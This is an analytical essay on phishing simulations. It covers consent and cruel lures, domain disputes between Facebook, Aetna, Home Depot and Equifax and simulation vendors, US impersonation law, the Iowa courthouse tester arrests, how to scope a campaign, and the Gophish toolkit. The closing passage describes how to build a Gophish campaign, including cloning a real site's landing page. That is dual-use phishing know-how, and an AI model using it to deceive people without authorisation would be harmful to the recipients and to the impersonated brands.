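Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California did ask for consent. According to its *Simulated Phishing*, the program, which has now ended, sent simulations only to people who had signed up, and the lab promised not to use the results to judge anyone's performance. The lures included employee evaluations and a problem with a performance review, which might have upset people who hadn't volunteered. For some lures, the security team invented an employee, added her to the staff directory and answered her phone, so suspicious recipients could call to check. However, volunteers may be more careful than their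 colleagues, so their click rate is a poor measure of the whole workforce's.

### Barred themes, debriefing and punishment

The most obvious remedy is to bar certain themes. Kron advises caution with termination, salary and bonuses after layoffs, and McNally with pay, bonuses, annual leave and personal hardship. McNally's list covers the Newfoundland, Tribune and GoDaddy emails, as well as one that Oregon Health & Science University sent in April 2022 offering up to $7,500 in pandemic assistance. The university apologized too, according to Associated Press' *OHSU apologizes after phishing test draws complaints* (2022). But McNally's list doesn't include disease outbreaks or championship rings.

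No list can prevent bad timing. Rob Anderson of the security firm Reliance Cyber told ITPro about a British police force that sent its officers a fairly typical phishing test a week after announcing a restructuring that was likely to include compulsory redundancies. The officers were angry, though apparently not about the subject of the email. Someone who knew about the restructuring could have postponed the test. Anderson recommends consulting HR, communications staff and senior leadership before a campaign, and Kron also suggests a second reader. The committee that approves templates at the Texas university already does this.

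If an employer publicly lists lures it will never use in tests, such as fake bonuses, some staff may conclude that any email about a bonus must be real. The employer would need to add that criminals may still send fake bonus emails.

Debriefing works better for lures that frighten people than for lures that promise them something. People who learn that there is no Ebola case may be angry, but they can stop worrying. The Newfoundland staff were hurt when they learned that the offer of a day off was fake, and a debriefing can only explain why the employer sent the email.

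The usual debriefing also misses many of the people who were deceived, because only those who follow the link see it. UC Santa Cruz's page *OOPS! You Clicked on a Simulated Phishing Email!* explains that the IT department sent the email, but someone who believed the Ebola email and didn't click wouldn't have seen such a page. Hall's message to the whole campus came a day later. An employer that uses an alarming lure should be ready to send everyone a correction within hours, even if this ends the test early.

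A rule against punishing people who click would help keep them reporting it, because people who expect trouble have a reason to keep quiet. Employers disagree about what counts as punishment. GoDaddy and MSG both sent people who clicked to compulsory training, which employees may see as punishment even if the employer sees it as help. But the rule wouldn't have prevented the anger in Newfoundland, where the unions mainly objected to the promise of paid leave itself.

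Of these measures, review by people who know what staff are going through looks the most useful, since it could have caught all five lures before anyone received them. Employers can also use lures that appear to come from outside the organization, so that nobody who falls for one can accuse their employer of breaking a promise. One KnowBe4 template told people that they were off the waiting list for Taylor Swift tickets. Employers sent it 17,600 times in 30 days, and 533 people clicked. However, such lures may use someone's name without their consent.

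### What an unkind lure shows about its sender

All five emails were simulations, regardless of how staff reacted. Johnson didn't know about the June Holiday email, but it was still part of the health authority's own security exercise. An employer's permission determines whether a message is an attack on that employer, but not whether the lure was acceptable to the people who received it or to anyone whose name was on it. *District cybersecurity test causes controversy*, an article in the school newspaper Hi's Eye, describes a district that tested its staff with a Starbucks gift card offer signed by the board of education. The board's president said that it had not authorized the use of its name.

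The cruelty of a lure is weak evidence that a criminal sent it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of attacks promise a bonus or extra leave, but only 5% of simulations do because employers are more cautious. Such a promise then halves the odds that the email is a simulation. If the odds were 4 to 1 in favor of a simulation before anyone read the email, they are still 2 to 1 afterwards.

A bonus theme would be much better evidence of a real attack to someone who knew that the employer had promised not to use bonus lures and had kept that promise. A domain registrar or an AI model usually won't have this information. Either could reasonably refuse to help with something like the June Holiday email because it would hurt people, but the request alone would not show that the person making it was a criminal.

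## Facebook's case against Wombat over lookalike domains

An employer that agrees to have its own staff phished can't give permission on behalf of the company whose name is on the email. In late 2020 Facebook tried to take five lookalike domains from Wombat Security Technologies, which sold phishing simulations to employers. The panelist accepted that Wombat ran a legitimate business but still ordered the domains transferred to Facebook.

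Facebook brought its case under the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), which people agree to when they register a .com address. A trademark owner files a complaint with a body such as the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), and one or three outside panelists decide the case from written submissions. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody, the policy allows only a complaint and an answer, and a trademark owner who wins gets the domain but no money.

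### Five domains and a year of letters

According to WIPO's decision in *Facebook, Inc. and Instagram, LLC v. WhoisGuard Protected, WhoisGuard, Inc* (2021), Wombat registered instagrarn.ai, instagrarn.net and instagrarn.org in April 2018, and facbook-login.com and facbook-login.net that December. The first three replace the "m" in Instagram with "rn", and the other two drop the "e" from Facebook. By December, Wombat belonged to Proofpoint, the security company whose platform UC San Diego Health used in its trial. Proofpoint had bought it earlier that year for $225 million, according to CRN's *Proofpoint Sues Facebook Over Use Of Lookalike Domains*.

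Facebook objected to facbook-login.com on 31 July 2019. Proofpoint's lawyers replied on 8 October that Wombat used the domain to teach its clients' employees about phishing. They said the training helped Facebook because people learned to tell its real emails from an impostor's. Facebook asked for the domain in March 2020 and sent three reminders before Wombat repeated its position in July. Facebook then looked further and found the other four domains, along with many more that resembled Microsoft, PayPal and Google. It filed its complaint on 1 December.

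All five domains led to a page headed "Proofpoint Security Awareness Training". On it, Proofpoint told visitors that it owned the site, that it used the domain to teach employees to avoid phishing, and that this was "not a malicious web page". It said the visitor's employer had probably sent the email that led them there, and suggested asking the employer's IT help desk about it. The page also linked to Proofpoint's commercial website.

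### How the panelist applied the three tests

The panelist, Robert Badgley, gave his decision on 25 January 2021. To win a domain, Facebook had to pass three tests.

The first was whether the domain was identical or confusingly similar to a trademark that Facebook or Instagram owned. This was easy to show, since both names are recognizable despite the misspellings. Wombat's reasons for choosing the misspellings did not matter at this stage.

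The second was whether Wombat lacked rights or legitimate interests in the domain. Under the policy, a registrant can have a legitimate interest if it used the domain to genuinely offer goods or services before the dispute. Noncommercial or fair use can also count, provided the registrant doesn't intend to mislead consumers for commercial gain or to tarnish the trademark. Wombat pointed to its training business. Badgley agreed the business was legitimate but said this did not automatically give Wombat a legitimate interest in domains that copied Facebook's trademarks.

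He criticized the landing page for not expressly denying a connection with Facebook, since a visitor might think Facebook had approved of the exercise. He also objected that the page's only useful link led to a company selling security products.

The third test was whether Wombat had registered and used the domain in bad faith. One of the policy's examples of bad faith is intentionally attracting people to a website for commercial gain by causing confusion about who runs or endorses it. Badgley thought the case fitted this example almost word for word. Wombat protested that it was not a bad actor. Badgley didn't dispute this, but he said bad faith under the policy didn't require malice.

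John Berryhill, a lawyer writing on the website Domain Name Wire, complained that Badgley had redefined "bad faith" to include good faith. The policy's wording supports Badgley on malice, since a company can try to profit from confusion without wishing anyone harm. But the example requires an intentional attempt to draw people to a website for gain, and it isn't clear that Wombat was trying to do that.

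### Who was opening the page

Badgley described the visitors as people looking for Facebook or Instagram who had landed on a security company's website instead. Cybersquatters commonly profit from a famous name this way, by catching people who mistype it. If Proofpoint's account is right, though, most of Wombat's visitors had clicked a link in an email that their employer had arranged for them to receive.

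Proofpoint described two pages in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief Under the Lanham Act* (2021), the lawsuit it filed after losing. Employees who clicked the link in a simulated email saw a training page, with a disclaimer that the employer had provided the simulation and that it might contain the name, brand or logo of "unaffiliated third parties". Only people who typed the domain into a browser saw the page that Badgley criticized, and his decision doesn't mention the training page.

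The division may not have been so clear, because the page for direct visitors also refers to "the email that led you here". Perhaps Proofpoint expected cautious employees to type in the domain to see what was there.

The training page has a disclaimer of any affiliation with the brands in the email, which partly addresses Badgley's first criticism, although it doesn't name Facebook. His second criticism is also weaker if most visitors were employees of existing customers, because someone who has just failed a phishing test at work is unlikely to buy a security platform. Wombat made its money by selling realistic tests to employers, and the link to Proofpoint's website probably added little.

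However, as with the Ebola email, people who believed the message and didn't click would see neither page.

### The landing page as notice to outsiders

Wombat's page was still useful because a registrar or worried employee investigating the domain could learn within seconds that it might belong to a simulation vendor, and which one.

But a criminal could copy the page's text and show it to anyone who types in the bare domain, while showing a fake login form to people who follow the full link from the email. To be sure, an investigator should find Proofpoint's contact details somewhere other than the page and ask whether the company owns the domain. Facebook had this kind of confirmation by October 2019, in the letter from Proofpoint's lawyers.

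The vendor's confirmation shows who controls the domain, but not whether an employer approved a particular email. The investigator has to ask the employer about that, as the page suggests.

A vendor could easily meet both of Badgley's criticisms by adding a sentence denying any connection with the imitated brand and removing the link to its own sales site. Later cases suggest that this wouldn't be enough to keep the domain, but the page would inform visitors better.

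### Proofpoint's lawsuit

A registrar carries out a UDRP decision after ten business days unless the losing side goes to court. On 9 February 2021, Proofpoint sued Facebook in Arizona, where the registrar Namecheap has its offices. Proofpoint asked for a ruling that its use of the five domains was lawful under the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute.

That act's cybersquatting provision is more favorable to a company like Wombat than Badgley's reading of the UDRP. It applies to people who have a "bad faith intent" to profit from someone else's trademark, and it protects those who had reasonable grounds to believe their use was fair or otherwise lawful. Proofpoint argued that it had such grounds. A court would have had to decide whether a vendor's sincere belief in the value of its training was enough when the trademark owner had told it to stop.

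Ilia Kolochenko, head of the web security company ImmuniWeb, thought Facebook had a good chance of winning. In SiliconANGLE's *Proofpoint sues Facebook over lookalike domain names used in security training* (2021), he said Facebook could argue that using its platform as an example of phishing might scare users away. He worried that a ruling would hinder legitimate training across the industry and suggested that Proofpoint pay Facebook for permission instead.

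Proofpoint dropped the case and agreed to hand over the domains before the court ruled (Cimpanu, 2021, *Proofpoint drops lawsuit, transfers phishing domains to Facebook*). The companies had apparently settled by June, when Proofpoint began emailing its customers about the change of ownership. Berryhill interpreted the dismissal as a sign that both sides had realized a decoy domain doesn't infringe anyone's trademark. That is hard to reconcile with the transfer, which gave Facebook what it had asked for. But a settlement doesn't show what the court would have decided, so the lawsuit is weak evidence for either side's view of the law.

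### Three cases against KnowBe4

Brand owners have since brought at least three UDRP cases against KnowBe4, another simulation vendor. KnowBe4 had registered at least two of the domains, those resembling Aetna and Equifax, on the same day in October 2020.

| Brand owner and decision | Domain | How KnowBe4 used it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aetna, August 2021 | help-aetna.com | An email offering a health care refund | KnowBe4 kept the domain |
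| Home Depot, May 2022 | homedepotcustomercenter.com | An email warning of a data breach | Transfer to Home Depot |
| Equifax, 2026 | equifax-credit.com | Kept in a library of simulation material | Transfer to Equifax |

The Aetna case shows how hard it can be for a brand owner to recognize a simulation. Aetna, a health insurer, told WIPO that the email was part of a phishing scam. A privacy service hid the domain owner's name, and Aetna learned that the owner was KnowBe4 only when the registrar disclosed it after the complaint was filed. Yet the two companies had spent eight months of 2020 arguing about KnowBe4's use of Aetna's trademarks. KnowBe4 called the complaint misleading, but WIPO's *Aetna Inc. v. On behalf of help-aetna.com owner* (2021) records that Aetna had changed lawyers since that dispute, and the panel did not think Aetna had misled it.

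An analyst on Aetna's own security staff also misidentified the email after examining it, reporting that an outsider was impersonating the company even though the email's headers showed a link to KnowBe4.

Aetna also said that worried people had called its customer service line about fake emails from the simulations, and that even some IT and HR staff at the organizations that bought its insurance plans couldn't explain where the emails came from. Aetna gave no count of the calls in the passages the panel quoted, but its claims are plausible because a careful recipient should check with the supposed sender.

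The panel let KnowBe4 keep the domain. It called fair use a "close call" but didn't decide the question, because it found no bad faith. KnowBe4 had reasonably believed that its use was fair, and it had taken precautions. There was no website at help-aetna.com, so nobody could reach KnowBe4's sales pages through it.

Aetna had compared the simulation to sending actors disguised as robbers into a bank. The panel replied that a security company that did this might show poor judgment and even be liable for the harm, but it wouldn't have broken the law against bank robbery unless it robbed the bank. The panel left any harm to Aetna for the courts to consider.

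The first two decisions gave vendors a bad incentive, because a vendor that read both might have concluded that it was safer to tell outsiders nothing. Wombat had explained itself to people who typed in its domains, and the explanation counted against it because it included a sales link. KnowBe4 showed such visitors an error message, which helped it win.

The Home Depot decision removed much of that incentive, because KnowBe4 lost without having a website. Its email came from thehomedepot@homedepotcustomercenter.com and told the recipient that a breach had exposed their email address and possibly their passwords. The recipient contacted Home Depot instead of clicking. The three panelists in Forum's *Home Depot Product Authority, LLC v. Domain Owner / Knowbe4* (2022) said that using the trademark without permission as a tool in a paid service was itself bad faith, and compared it to playing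 someone's music at a paid concert without paying royalties.

The comparison isn't very good, because copyright gives a composer control over many public performances of a song, whereas trademark rights are narrower and mostly protect against confusion. The panelists also said that nobody can gain a legitimate interest in a domain based on a trademark they have no authority to use. Taken literally, this would rule out fair use, which the policy expressly allows.

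The panelists had a stronger objection to the email's content, which falsely told one of Home Depot's customers that the company had suffered a breach. They pointed out that KnowBe4 could have written a phishing email without that claim. Real criminals do send fake breach notices, but Home Depot had not agreed to have its reputation used for training.

The Internet Commerce Association's *UDRP Complaint with 200+ Annexes Draws Sharp Rebuke from Three-Member Panel* summarizes the Equifax decision. The panelists reasoned that well-known brands make simulations more effective and so more valuable to sell, which meant KnowBe4 was using Equifax's name for commercial gain. They also held KnowBe4's earlier loss in the Home Depot case against it. After that case, KnowBe4 knew that some brand owners objected and that it might be breaking the policy, but it kept the domain and hired lawyers to defend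 it.

Badgley was one of the three panelists. Another was Christopher Gibson, who had presided over the Aetna case and now changed his mind. He wrote that there was no evidence that KnowBe4 had used invented brands or generic terms instead, and that its argument would let a vendor register any number of famous names. He also thought the practice pushed the confusion and damage to reputation onto trademark owners and the public.

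Zak Muscovitch, the association's general counsel, doubted that the UDRP was the right place to settle this. He argued that almost everything a company does indirectly furthers its commercial gain, and that the policy was meant for people who use a domain to exploit confusion in ordinary ways, such as diverting customers or harvesting passwords. He has a point about the policy's text, since KnowBe4 wasn't trying to lure Equifax's customers to a website. But Gibson's worry about numbers is also reasonable, because a few vendors could register thousands of lookalike domains and leave each brand to find out which were harmless.

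UDRP panels decide each case on its own facts, according to WIPO's guide to their decisions, so a future panel could side with a vendor again. But vendors have lost three of these four cases, and the panelist who presided over the one they won no longer agrees with that decision.

An employer that registers a lookalike domain for its own tests might do better than a vendor, because the decisions rely heavily on the vendor's profits. Motive also helped Philippe Caturegli, a security researcher who sold nothing. He registered optic2000.ad after discovering that a French optical group's network relied on that domain even though the group didn't own it, which put the group's passwords at risk. He told the group and offered it the domain for free. Raheja (2026), in *$200,000 Asking Price, But One Fatal Problem*, reports that the panel recognized this as legitimate cybersecurity research. But Caturegli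 was protecting the trademark's owner, while an employer imitating a bank would be using the bank's name for its own purposes.

### How vendors handle objections

Vendors generally say they don't need a brand's consent. KnowBe4's *Why Using Brands Is An Essential Element Of Phishing Simulations* calls the idea that a customer needs written authorization a scare tactic by competitors. Some vendors will remove a brand if its owner complains. Hook Security's *Prohibited Brands and Institution Logos in Phishing Simulations* says the company withdrew its Chick-fil-A, GoFundMe and Internal Revenue Service templates after each organization asked it to, and tells customers not to make their own. Since February 2024, any organization has been able to ask PhishingBox to remove its branding from the company's templates, according to PhishingBox's *Fair Use Policy*.

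Vendors can easily comply with removal requests, but the brand owner has to discover the simulation first and then repeat the request to every vendor.

Vendors also rely on disclaimers. PhishingBox recommends that customers keep them when they write their own templates. KnowBe4's *Trademark and Copyright Issues* describes sample wording at the bottom of its training page, which explains that any logo is there for instruction and that its owner is not connected with KnowBe4 or the employer. Such a disclaimer is a fair correction for people who click, but the people who called Aetna and the one who contacted Home Depot had no reason to see it.

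Asking brand owners for consent first would be more work, but it would be courteous and could help brands identify simulations. A vendor could give each brand a list of the domains it planned to use, without revealing which employers would use them or when. If a customer called about a strange email, the brand could check the list to verify that the domain belonged to a simulation. Brand owners might refuse, and vendors would then have to use other companies' names or invent some.

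### Bank, delivery and tax notices under US law

The UDRP covers only domain names. If an employer copies a bank's logo into an email but sends it from an unrelated domain, the bank has to rely on other laws.

The main question in trademark law is whether people are likely to be confused about who made something or whether the trademark's owner sponsored or approved it. US courts recognize some fair uses of a brand's name, such as a garage advertising that it repairs Volkswagens. A simulated bank email doesn't fit fair use well because, unlike the garage's ad, it is designed to make people think it came from the brand's owner.

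Vendors have a better argument, which is that the confusion is brief and isn't used to sell anything. Nobody opens an account with the wrong bank because of a phishing test, and the training page soon corrects anyone who clicks. But Equifax argued that initial confusion matters even if it ends, and the owner of a famous brand can also object to uses that harm the brand's reputation without confusing anyone.

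Copying the logo also raises a copyright question. PhishingBox argues that this is fair use because the logo is used to teach security instead of to market the brand. That reasonably describes the whole exercise, but inside the email the logo still identifies the sender, as it usually does.

No court appears to have decided whether a phishing simulation makes fair use of the brand it copies, and the one lawsuit that might have settled part of the question ended without a ruling. Mimecast's *Engage*, a help page for another vendor's simulation product, is therefore too confident when it tells customers they can use company logos without risking infringement.

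Since April 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has also prohibited people from falsely posing as a business or government body in a way that is material and affects commerce. The rule has no exception for training. The part about businesses could apply to a fake notice from a bank or FedEx, and the part about government to one from the US Postal Service. An employer could argue that testing its own staff, and quickly telling them the truth, isn't the kind of commercial deception the rule is meant to stop. That seems a sensible reading, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

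Simulated tax notices carry the clearest legal risk. Federal law (31 U.S.C. § 333) restricts the use of the names and symbols of the Treasury and its agencies, including the IRS, in business activities or solicitations that could give a false impression of official approval or connection. A disclaimer does not affect whether someone has violated the statute, so the statement on a vendor's training page that the brands are unaffiliated would be no defense. An employer could still argue that the statute does not cover internal exercises, but this too appears to be undecided.

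Officials have discouraged such tests for years. In *Tax-themed phishing exercises* (2018), a thread on the Educause Security Discussion mailing list, Karl Hassler of the University of Delaware warned colleagues at other universities that the IRS strongly discouraged such exercises. Cameron Dixon (2018) of the Department of Homeland Security replied with links to the Treasury statute and to 18 U.S.C. § 709, which covers misuse of various federal names. Federal Student Aid's *Guidance About Use of Protected Brands and Official Government Names* tells colleges to keep federal agencies' logos and trademarks out of their phishing exercises. Mimecast bars government names and logos in the US and Britain, and advises customers to avoid tax themes altogether.

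These restrictions can help recipients identify real attacks. A staff notice on Blue Nation Online, *tax related phishing*, explains that the IRS prohibits simulations using its brand, so employees will never get a test that impersonates it. This rule, like a promise not to use bonus lures, helps only if the employer follows it.

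## The Iowa courthouse arrests and the limits of a written scope

A security test may also lack permission from people other than brand owners. In September 2019, an Iowa sheriff had two security testers arrested for breaking into a county courthouse, although they carried a letter of authorization from the state's court system. Their test was physical and involved no phishing, but red teams that send phishing emails rely on the same kind of paperwork, and it can fail to protect them in the same ways.

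The testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, worked for the security firm Coalfire. Their client was the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts and had hired Coalfire for similar work in 2015. According to Associated Press' *Iowa* (2019), the court administration's head of information technology signed the new $75,000 contract on 28 May. It named the Judicial Branch Building and the Polk County Courthouse, both in Des Moines, and the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel.

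### What the papers allowed

The paperwork included a service order, rules of engagement, and a letter for the testers to show anyone who stopped them. The terms allowed them to impersonate staff, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas, as KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reported. They could pick locks but not force doors open or subvert alarms. When Coalfire asked whether to tell local police in advance, the courts' IT director marked "no", according to Security Today's *Men Arrested For Breaking Into Iowa Courthouse* (2019).

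The papers were inconsistent about hours. One clause gave 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. Mountain time, although Iowa is in the Central time zone. Another allowed physical tests "during the day and evening". The testers later sued, and *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026) interprets the second clause as covering 6 p.m. to 6 a.m.

Court officials understood the contract differently. They told a state Senate committee that tests outside business hours needed their approval and that they knew of no request for it, according to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019). They had expected testers to do things such as sit at an open desk and see whether anyone challenged them, and they thought the lockpicks were for secure areas under the courts' own control. But *De Mercurio and Wynn's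 Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) says the client specifically asked the two men to focus on covert entry after hours.

One episode supports the testers. They got into the Judicial Branch Building after hours and left a business card on an employee's desk. The next morning, 10 September, a court employee congratulated them by email. So before the testers went to Dallas County, at least one person on the client's side knew about a night-time entry and apparently didn't object.

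### The night of the arrests

DeMercurio and Wynn reached the Dallas County Courthouse around midnight and found a door unlocked. They closed it, let it lock, and reopened it by slipping a piece of plastic through the gap. They then set off the alarm and waited, because they were also testing the response.

The testers' court filing is the most detailed account of what followed. It gives only their side, but it relies heavily on police body-camera video and sworn testimony. At 12:41 a.m. the testers handed a deputy their driver's licenses and the letter. A sergeant phoned Andrew Shirley, one of three court employees who had signed the letter, and Shirley said he thought it covered the situation. At 12:53 the sergeant told his colleagues the two men were "good to go".

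Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived about three minutes later. He told the testers that the courthouse belonged to the county, not the courts, and soon told his deputies to take them to jail. The deputies arrested them at 1:04.

Dan Goodin of Ars Technica, quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, gave a less favorable account of the phone calls. He wrote that one person listed on the letter didn't answer and another didn't believe the men had permission for physical intrusions. Both accounts could be true, since the letter listed several people. The call to Shirley is well supported because his written statement and the sergeant's testimony agree about it.

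The testers spent about 20 hours in custody on suspicion of burglary and possessing burglary tools. A magistrate raised their bail from $5,000 to $50,000 each. She later said in an affidavit that nobody had told her the courts had hired them, and that she would have considered releasing them without bail if she had known.

Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass in October and dropped them on 30 January 2020. The testers sued the county and Leonard. According to the testers' lawyer, Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, the defendants agreed on 21 January 2026 to pay them $600,000 to end the lawsuit. The settlement doesn't decide whether the courts had the power to authorize a break-in at a county building, though DeMercurio and Wynn say it confirms that their work was authorized.

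### Whose courthouse it was

Leonard mainly objected to the client's authority. *Coalfire CEO Tom McAndrew statement* (McAndrew, 2019) quotes an email in which the sheriff wrote that "the State had no authority to authorize a break-in". Years later Leonard testified that he also hadn't believed Shirley, but the sergeant agreed under oath that Leonard's whole argument that night was about the state's authority.

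Leonard had a reasonable case on this point. The county owned the building, kept other offices there and relied on the sheriff for security. However, the courts used their space rent-free, a judge chaired the courthouse security committee, and the state's supreme court had banned weapons even from the public areas of courthouses. A law firm that investigated for the courts concluded that they seemed to have authority over security in the areas they oversaw. The Associated Press (2019) reported that it was unclear whether this authority extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. The testers had come in through an outside door, where the courts' authority was presumably unclear.

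Coalfire could have discovered the problem beforehand. Court officials said they had told the firm in 2015 that they didn't control the courthouses, though they may not have repeated this in 2019. Coalfire wrote the 2019 contract, and no lawyer for the courts reviewed it. Tom McAndrew, Coalfire's chief executive, told KrebsOnSecurity that his firm hadn't understood what the state owned and what the county owned. Chris Nickerson, who founded the testing firm Lares Consulting, said testers should ask clients whether the city, the state and the building's owner all agree. That seems fair, since a firm that had done hundreds of these tests was better placed to think of the question than a court's IT department.

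Phishing tests can run into the same problem, as when Michigan Democrats approved the VoteBuilder test without the national party's agreement.

### Whether the break-in was within scope

Even if the courts had authority over the whole building, the testers still had to stay within the agreed terms. Leonard argued that they had broken the rule against forcing doors because they used a tool. This argument is weak, since the contract allowed lockpicking and nobody reported damage to the Dallas County doors. Polk County's sheriff did report physical damage to facilities in that county. Leonard also accused the testers of trying to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied. When their lawyer questioned him under oath, he could not provide any evidence for this accusation.

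His complaint about the hours is stronger. Half past midnight is outside the 6-to-6 clause, and many people wouldn't call it evening. The investigators found the contract ambiguous and concluded that neither side had acted deceptively. When two clauses conflict, the tester should ask the client to confirm in writing which one applies before going in, because a deputy at the door can't be expected to choose between them.

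### Whether the deputies could check

The deputies took about 12 minutes, in the middle of the night, to reach someone who confirmed the test. Few people who have to judge a suspicious email get confirmation that quickly. The Thrift Savings Plan waited far longer for the Army to answer.

But the contacts' phone numbers came from the letter. A burglar could carry a fake letter that listed an accomplice's number, so calling it isn't an independent check. Leonard says he finally believed that the people on the letter worked for the state the next morning, after talking to Chris Patterson, a court administrator he already knew and trusted. Patterson's word was better evidence because Leonard had chosen whom to ask. The deputies could have made a similar check by looking up a number for the courts themselves.

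Even a perfect check of this kind would not have answered Leonard's main objection. Shirley could confirm that the courts had ordered the test, but only the county could say whether it had agreed, and nobody had asked the county. If the courts had told one senior county official in confidence, that person could have objected beforehand or vouched for the testers that night, and the deputies responding to the alarm still wouldn't have known about the test in advance.

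After the investigation, Iowa's chief justice ordered a lawyer to review every testing contract and the state court administrator to approve each one personally, with input from sheriffs and others. He also banned physical break-ins and tests outside business hours. Consulting sheriffs and others addresses what went wrong in Dallas County. The ban is harder to justify, because burglars also break in after hours and these tests had found a courthouse door unlocked at midnight.

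### What formal testing rules require

The US standards institute NIST gives general advice on these documents in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008). NIST defines rules of engagement as giving testers authority to carry out defined activities without asking for further permission. The guide's template covers the people involved and how to reach them, the schedule, the systems to be tested, data handling, and what to do if something goes wrong. The test team's leader and the organization's senior management sign at the end. For social engineering, which includes phishing, NIST advises using the results to improve the organization's security, not to single out individuals.

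The Iowa documents covered many of these topics. A template can remind people to write down an address, but somebody still has to find out who controls the building.

The European rules for banks and other financial firms go further, because they involve a regulator. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, firms that authorities select must generally have testers attack their live systems at least every three years. The testing standards, which the European Commission adopted in 2025, require the firm to submit a scope document for the authority's approval. The testers' plan must set out which techniques they may and may not use, including ethical limits on social engineering. The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks. TIBER-EU is now one way to meet DORA's requirements.

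If a test includes systems run by an outside technology provider, DORA also requires the financial firm to take the steps needed to secure the provider's participation, and the firm remains fully responsible for the test. The Iowa contract had no similar arrangement for the county.

The regulator's involvement makes secrecy less risky, because someone outside both the firm and the testing company knows about the test in advance and can confirm that it is real. In Iowa, only people who worked for the client or the contractor could confirm the test. Most employers have no such regulator, though, and a stranger who receives a suspicious email may not know which authority to ask.

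### What a phishing scope should contain

The signer should have authority to act for the employer on both its computer systems and its staff. A head of IT may control every mailbox but have no authority to deceive a subsidiary's employees or agency workers employed by another firm. A lawyer should check the signer's authority before anyone signs.

The scope should list the targets by email address. "All staff" is too vague, because a company mailing list can include contractors, people on long-term leave and suppliers who work on site. The scope should also list the domains that the testers will send from and link to, so that the security team can look up a suspicious domain.

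Permission for "social engineering" could cover anything from a parcel notice to a fake summons, so the client should approve each brand and each pretext (the story used in the lure). For every outside brand, the scope should record whether the owner has agreed, refused or not been asked. This record doesn't replace the owner's consent, which was missing in Facebook's dispute with Wombat, but it makes someone consider the question before the email goes out.

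Barred themes need their own entry, along with the name of someone who will check the lures' timing shortly before they go out.

Phishing tests can capture passwords, which have no close equivalent in a building test. A training campaign doesn't need to collect them, and the NHS's doesn't, but a red team may need one to log in. If so, the scope should specify who can see the passwords, which systems the testers may enter, when they must delete the passwords and when staff must change them. Ownership can matter here too, because an employee's password may open an account at an outside payroll company, and the employer may have no right to let testers into that company's systems.

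The dates and hours should appear once, with the right time zone. The emergency contacts should be reachable whenever lures are going out and have the power to stop the campaign. A worried recipient should be able to reach them through the employer's published switchboard number, not only through a number the testers provide.

### Four lures judged against one scope

Suppose a pump manufacturer with 600 employees hires a testing firm to run a phishing campaign. The company and its scope are invented.

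| Field | What the company agrees |
|---|---|
| Signer | The managing director, after review by the company's lawyer and head of HR |
| Targets | The 600 employees on an attached list, at their work addresses |
| Domains | Two lookalike domains of the company's own web address, both listed |
| Brands and pretexts | Routine notices from the company's IT desk and its travel agency |
| Barred themes | Pay, bonuses, leave, job losses and illness |
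| Passwords | The landing page discards them and records only that someone submitted one |
| Dates | Monday 1 March to Friday 26 March, 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. UK time; landing pages stay up for two more weeks |
| Emergency contacts | The head of security and a deputy, through the main switchboard |
| Brand owner's position | The travel agency has agreed in writing; nobody has asked any other company |

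The testers first propose a notice from the IT desk telling people that their mailbox is nearly full and asking them to sign in. They plan to send it to 200 people on the list at 10 a.m. on Tuesday 9 March. This is within scope if the sign-in page copies the company's own. If it copies Microsoft's, the testers are using a brand nobody has approved, even though the email names only the IT desk.

Their next idea is a message from the travel agency about an unclaimed refund for a business trip. The brand's owner has agreed and the targets are on the list, but the scope bars lures about pay. The testers could argue that a refund isn't pay, but an employee who has waited weeks for the company to repay a hotel bill might think it is. This resembles the argument over whether opening a door with a tool counts as forcing it. Before sending anything, the testers should get a written answer from the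 managing director or someone the director has named to settle such questions.

The testers also want to email the accounts staff of a firm that supplies the manufacturer with metal castings. The lure would come from the manufacturer's purchasing department and ask them to confirm their bank details on a new payment site. This would be a realistic test, because criminals do pose as customers. The manufacturer can allow the use of its own name, but the lure is outside the written scope. Adding the supplier's addresses to the list wouldn't fix that, because the managing director has no authority over the supplier's staff. The supplier's security team could call the switchboard and learn who had ordered the email, but the supplier still wouldn't have agreed to it unless its own management had signed too. A general right to audit the supplier's security probably wouldn't be enough, unless the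 contract clearly allowed the manufacturer to deceive the supplier's employees.

Finally, the testers fall behind and want to send the mailbox notice to the remaining 400 people on Tuesday 30 March. The wording, sender and landing page would not change, but the testers' permission ended on the 26th. The managing director could bring the lure within scope by agreeing in writing to extend the campaign. Without an extension, the security team should treat the email as a possible attack, even though the domain is on its list. A criminal who had broken into the testers' server could send the same message from the same address, and the mail filter would let it through if nobody had removed the exception made for the campaign. A lure that the testers sent on the 25th was authorized, even if an employee doesn't open it until 30 March, and the landing page is still up to explain it.

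## Gophish, a tool used by testers and attackers

Most outsiders never see a simulation's scope document. A security researcher who scans the internet for phishing servers may find only lookalike domains and the software behind them, which is sometimes Gophish, a free toolkit for running phishing campaigns.

Jordan Wright started Gophish in 2013. The project's introductory page, *Open-Source Phishing Toolkit*, says the tool is for businesses and penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. Anyone can download it and change the code. By May 2025, GitHub users had starred the project about 12,500 times and made about 2,550 copies of it, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. The security firm CyberCX says consultancies and companies' own security teams widely use Gophish, and the University of Dayton has a 21-page guide to setting it up.

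### How a campaign works

The operator starts with an email template and a group of targets, which can come from a spreadsheet. A "sending profile" holds the mail server's details and the address the email seems to come from. For the landing page, the operator can enter the address of a real website, and Gophish will copy its code. A campaign combines these and keeps a timeline of what each recipient does.

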